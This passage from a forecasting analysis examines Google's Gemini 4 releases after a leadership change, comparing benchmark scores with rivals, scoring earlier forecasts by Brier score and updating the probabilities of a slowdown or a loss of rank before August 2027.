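If Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is still 156, Google has gained 13.6 points since August, more than the 8.9 needed to avoid a slowdown. If Epoch AI has raised that score to 159, as it did for the other recent models, the gain is 10.6. The earlier trend then rises to 13.4 points a year and the threshold to 10.0, so Google passes by only 0.6. The conversion is based on only four models and could be off by more than that, so the slowdown forecast is 3% rather than zero. It is still low because Google has until August 2027 to raise its best score, and a weaker model can't lower it.

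**November.** Carbon led for less than three weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and the next day Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Neon third with 61 points, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Neon scored one point higher than Carbon, cost about 17% less per task and finished in about 21 minutes instead of 36, so the gain is mostly in efficiency. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) also emphasises the lower cost.

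Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) still calls Carbon its most powerful model, though Neon scored higher on the outside index. It also describes Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster model for everyday coding that doesn't affect Google's best score. Google released Carbon to developers and the public the same month, so the scores no longer depend on restricted access.

Artificial Analysis rescored Carbon between the two releases, lowering its coding-agent score from 59 in October to 55 in November. Neon scored 59 in November. A forecaster who compared that with Carbon's October score would see no improvement, but the two November scores show a four-point gain.

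In early September Google was 12 points behind on the ECI. In November, using the same rough conversion, Neon was probably within a point or two of GPT-6.2 Astra. A gap of at least 8 points counts as a loss of rank. Such a gap could open again quickly, as it did when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the question closes on a single day, so 16% is reasonable even though Google has nearly caught up.

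### Why the Gemini 4 models are weak evidence about the new leaders

Argon's training data ends in March 2026, according to Mowshowitz. So Google probably planned the model, assembled its data and started training it while Hassabis was chief executive and Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer were still there. Carbon followed four weeks after Argon at the same price, and Neon three weeks after that. Both are probably later versions of work already under way, since nobody can plan, train and test a new flagship in that time.

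So the recovery would have been about equally likely whether Kavukcuoglu proves a good leader or a poor one, and its likelihood ratio for that question is close to 1. It matters a great deal for the three forecast questions, which concern only Google's scores, but it is hardly any evidence about whether the change was wise.

The new leaders could more easily have affected the timing. Four models in seven weeks is fast for any developer. That pace fits the view that putting one person in charge speeds up decisions, but it also fits a backlog, in which delayed models all become ready at once. Suppose, as a guess, that faster decisions would produce such a burst 40% of the time and a backlog alone 25% of the time. A forecaster who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should then put 62% on faster decisions. Google's pace in the first half of 2027 will be much better evidence,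 because a backlog runs out.

The first real test will be a flagship that Google trained from the start under Kavukcuoglu. Argon came out about six months after its knowledge cutoff. If the next flagship takes as long, a model whose data run to September 2026 would appear around March 2027. If it instead took eleven months from the start of training to release, as GPT-4 did, it would appear in July 2027, only weeks before the questions close. Outsiders could recognise the model by a knowledge cutoff later than August 2026 and Google's description of it as a new pretraining run. They would need both, because a developer can add recent data to an old model in later training.

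Even that test will be imperfect. Kavukcuoglu was already running much of the technical work before the change, so Gemini 4 was partly his. A weak successor to Gemini 4 might be evidence that losing Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer hurt Google more than losing Hassabis did, but the scores alone cannot show whether it did.

### What people expected in August

Reporters covering the change in August mostly explained it. Nolan listed the late flagship and the exits but didn't predict how they would affect Google's models, so there are few predictions to score. The clearest optimists, Pichai and Hassabis, were also the two people with the most to gain. Pichai wrote that he was excited about the upcoming models, and Hassabis told staff that Gemini 4 was making great progress. They were right about that, and unlike outsiders they had probably seen the early results. But executives would have written the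 same about a failing project, so a forecaster could not have used their optimism as evidence.

Investors were more pessimistic, at least for a day. Alphabet's shares fell 4%, but this is hard to convert into a forecast about Gemini because the share price also reflects advertising, cloud services and Alphabet's other businesses. Investors also learned on the same day that four senior researchers were leaving, so the fall was not a reaction to Hassabis's move alone.

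The talent-loss reading implies that Google should have fallen further behind. It fell further behind for four weeks and then caught up, so observers who checked only in September would have reached the opposite conclusion about the departures from those who checked only in November. In late November, Mowshowitz described the feedback on Neon as remarkably positive in *AI #196*.

### Scoring the forecast

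Only the halt question has a final score. The August forecast of 5% scores $0.05^2=0.0025$, compared with 0.04 for the 20% base rate and 0.25 for the 50% rate from all six cases. The question was fairly easy because Google's flagship was late but nearly finished.

The other two questions settle in 2027. If both settle as No, the August forecasts will have an average Brier score of

$$
\frac{0.05^2+0.21^2+0.26^2}{3}\approx 0.038
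$$

The 20% base rate for each question would have scored 0.040. That rate already allows for Google's money and chips, so the other three adjustments, and the judgements they required, would have improved the score by 0.002. A forecast of "no change" would have scored 0. If Google does lose rank, the average score would be 0.20 for the August forecasts, 0.24 for the base rates and 0.33 for "no change".

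Three related questions about one company aren't enough to rank the methods. But most of the accuracy came from choosing the right past cases, and the adjustments mattered only for the halt.

### The forecast in December 2026

As of December 2026, the halt question has settled as No. The forecast for 5 August 2027 is a 3% chance of a slowdown and a 16% chance of a loss of rank.

Epoch AI's scores for Carbon and Neon could change the slowdown forecast most. If both are below 167, Google might be short of the threshold after all, and the chance of a slowdown should rise to about 12%. Scores near 170 would make a slowdown almost impossible.

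More could change the forecast for rank. The ratios in the table are judgements.

| Event before August 2027 | Likelihood ratio | Chance of losing rank |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first flagship trained entirely under Kavukcuoglu comes within 2 points of the best rival | 0.5 | 9% |
| Google moves many of Gemini's chips to other uses | 1.3 | 20% |
| Google releases no better model by 10 March 2027, 112 days after Neon | 1.5 | 22% |
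| Kavukcuoglu leaves, or a group of Gemini researchers follows Dean or Shazeer | 2 | 28% |
| A rival opens a lead of 8 points by May and Google has announced no answer | 3 | 36% |

A forecaster who sees two of these events should not simply multiply their ratios. A long silence from Google and a rival's 8-point lead, for example, would often be two signs of the same fact. If a safety pause explains the silence, the ratio for that row should be lower.

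Kavukcuoglu's own models may barely appear before August 2027, so the forecaster should also ask about the following year. An ordinary developer whose progress slowed by 5 to 10% after losing its leaders would have a 29% to 34% chance of a slowdown. Google's strong autumn will also raise the trend it has to match. About 35% is a fair starting forecast for a slowdown between August 2027 and August 2028, more than ten times the figure for the current year.
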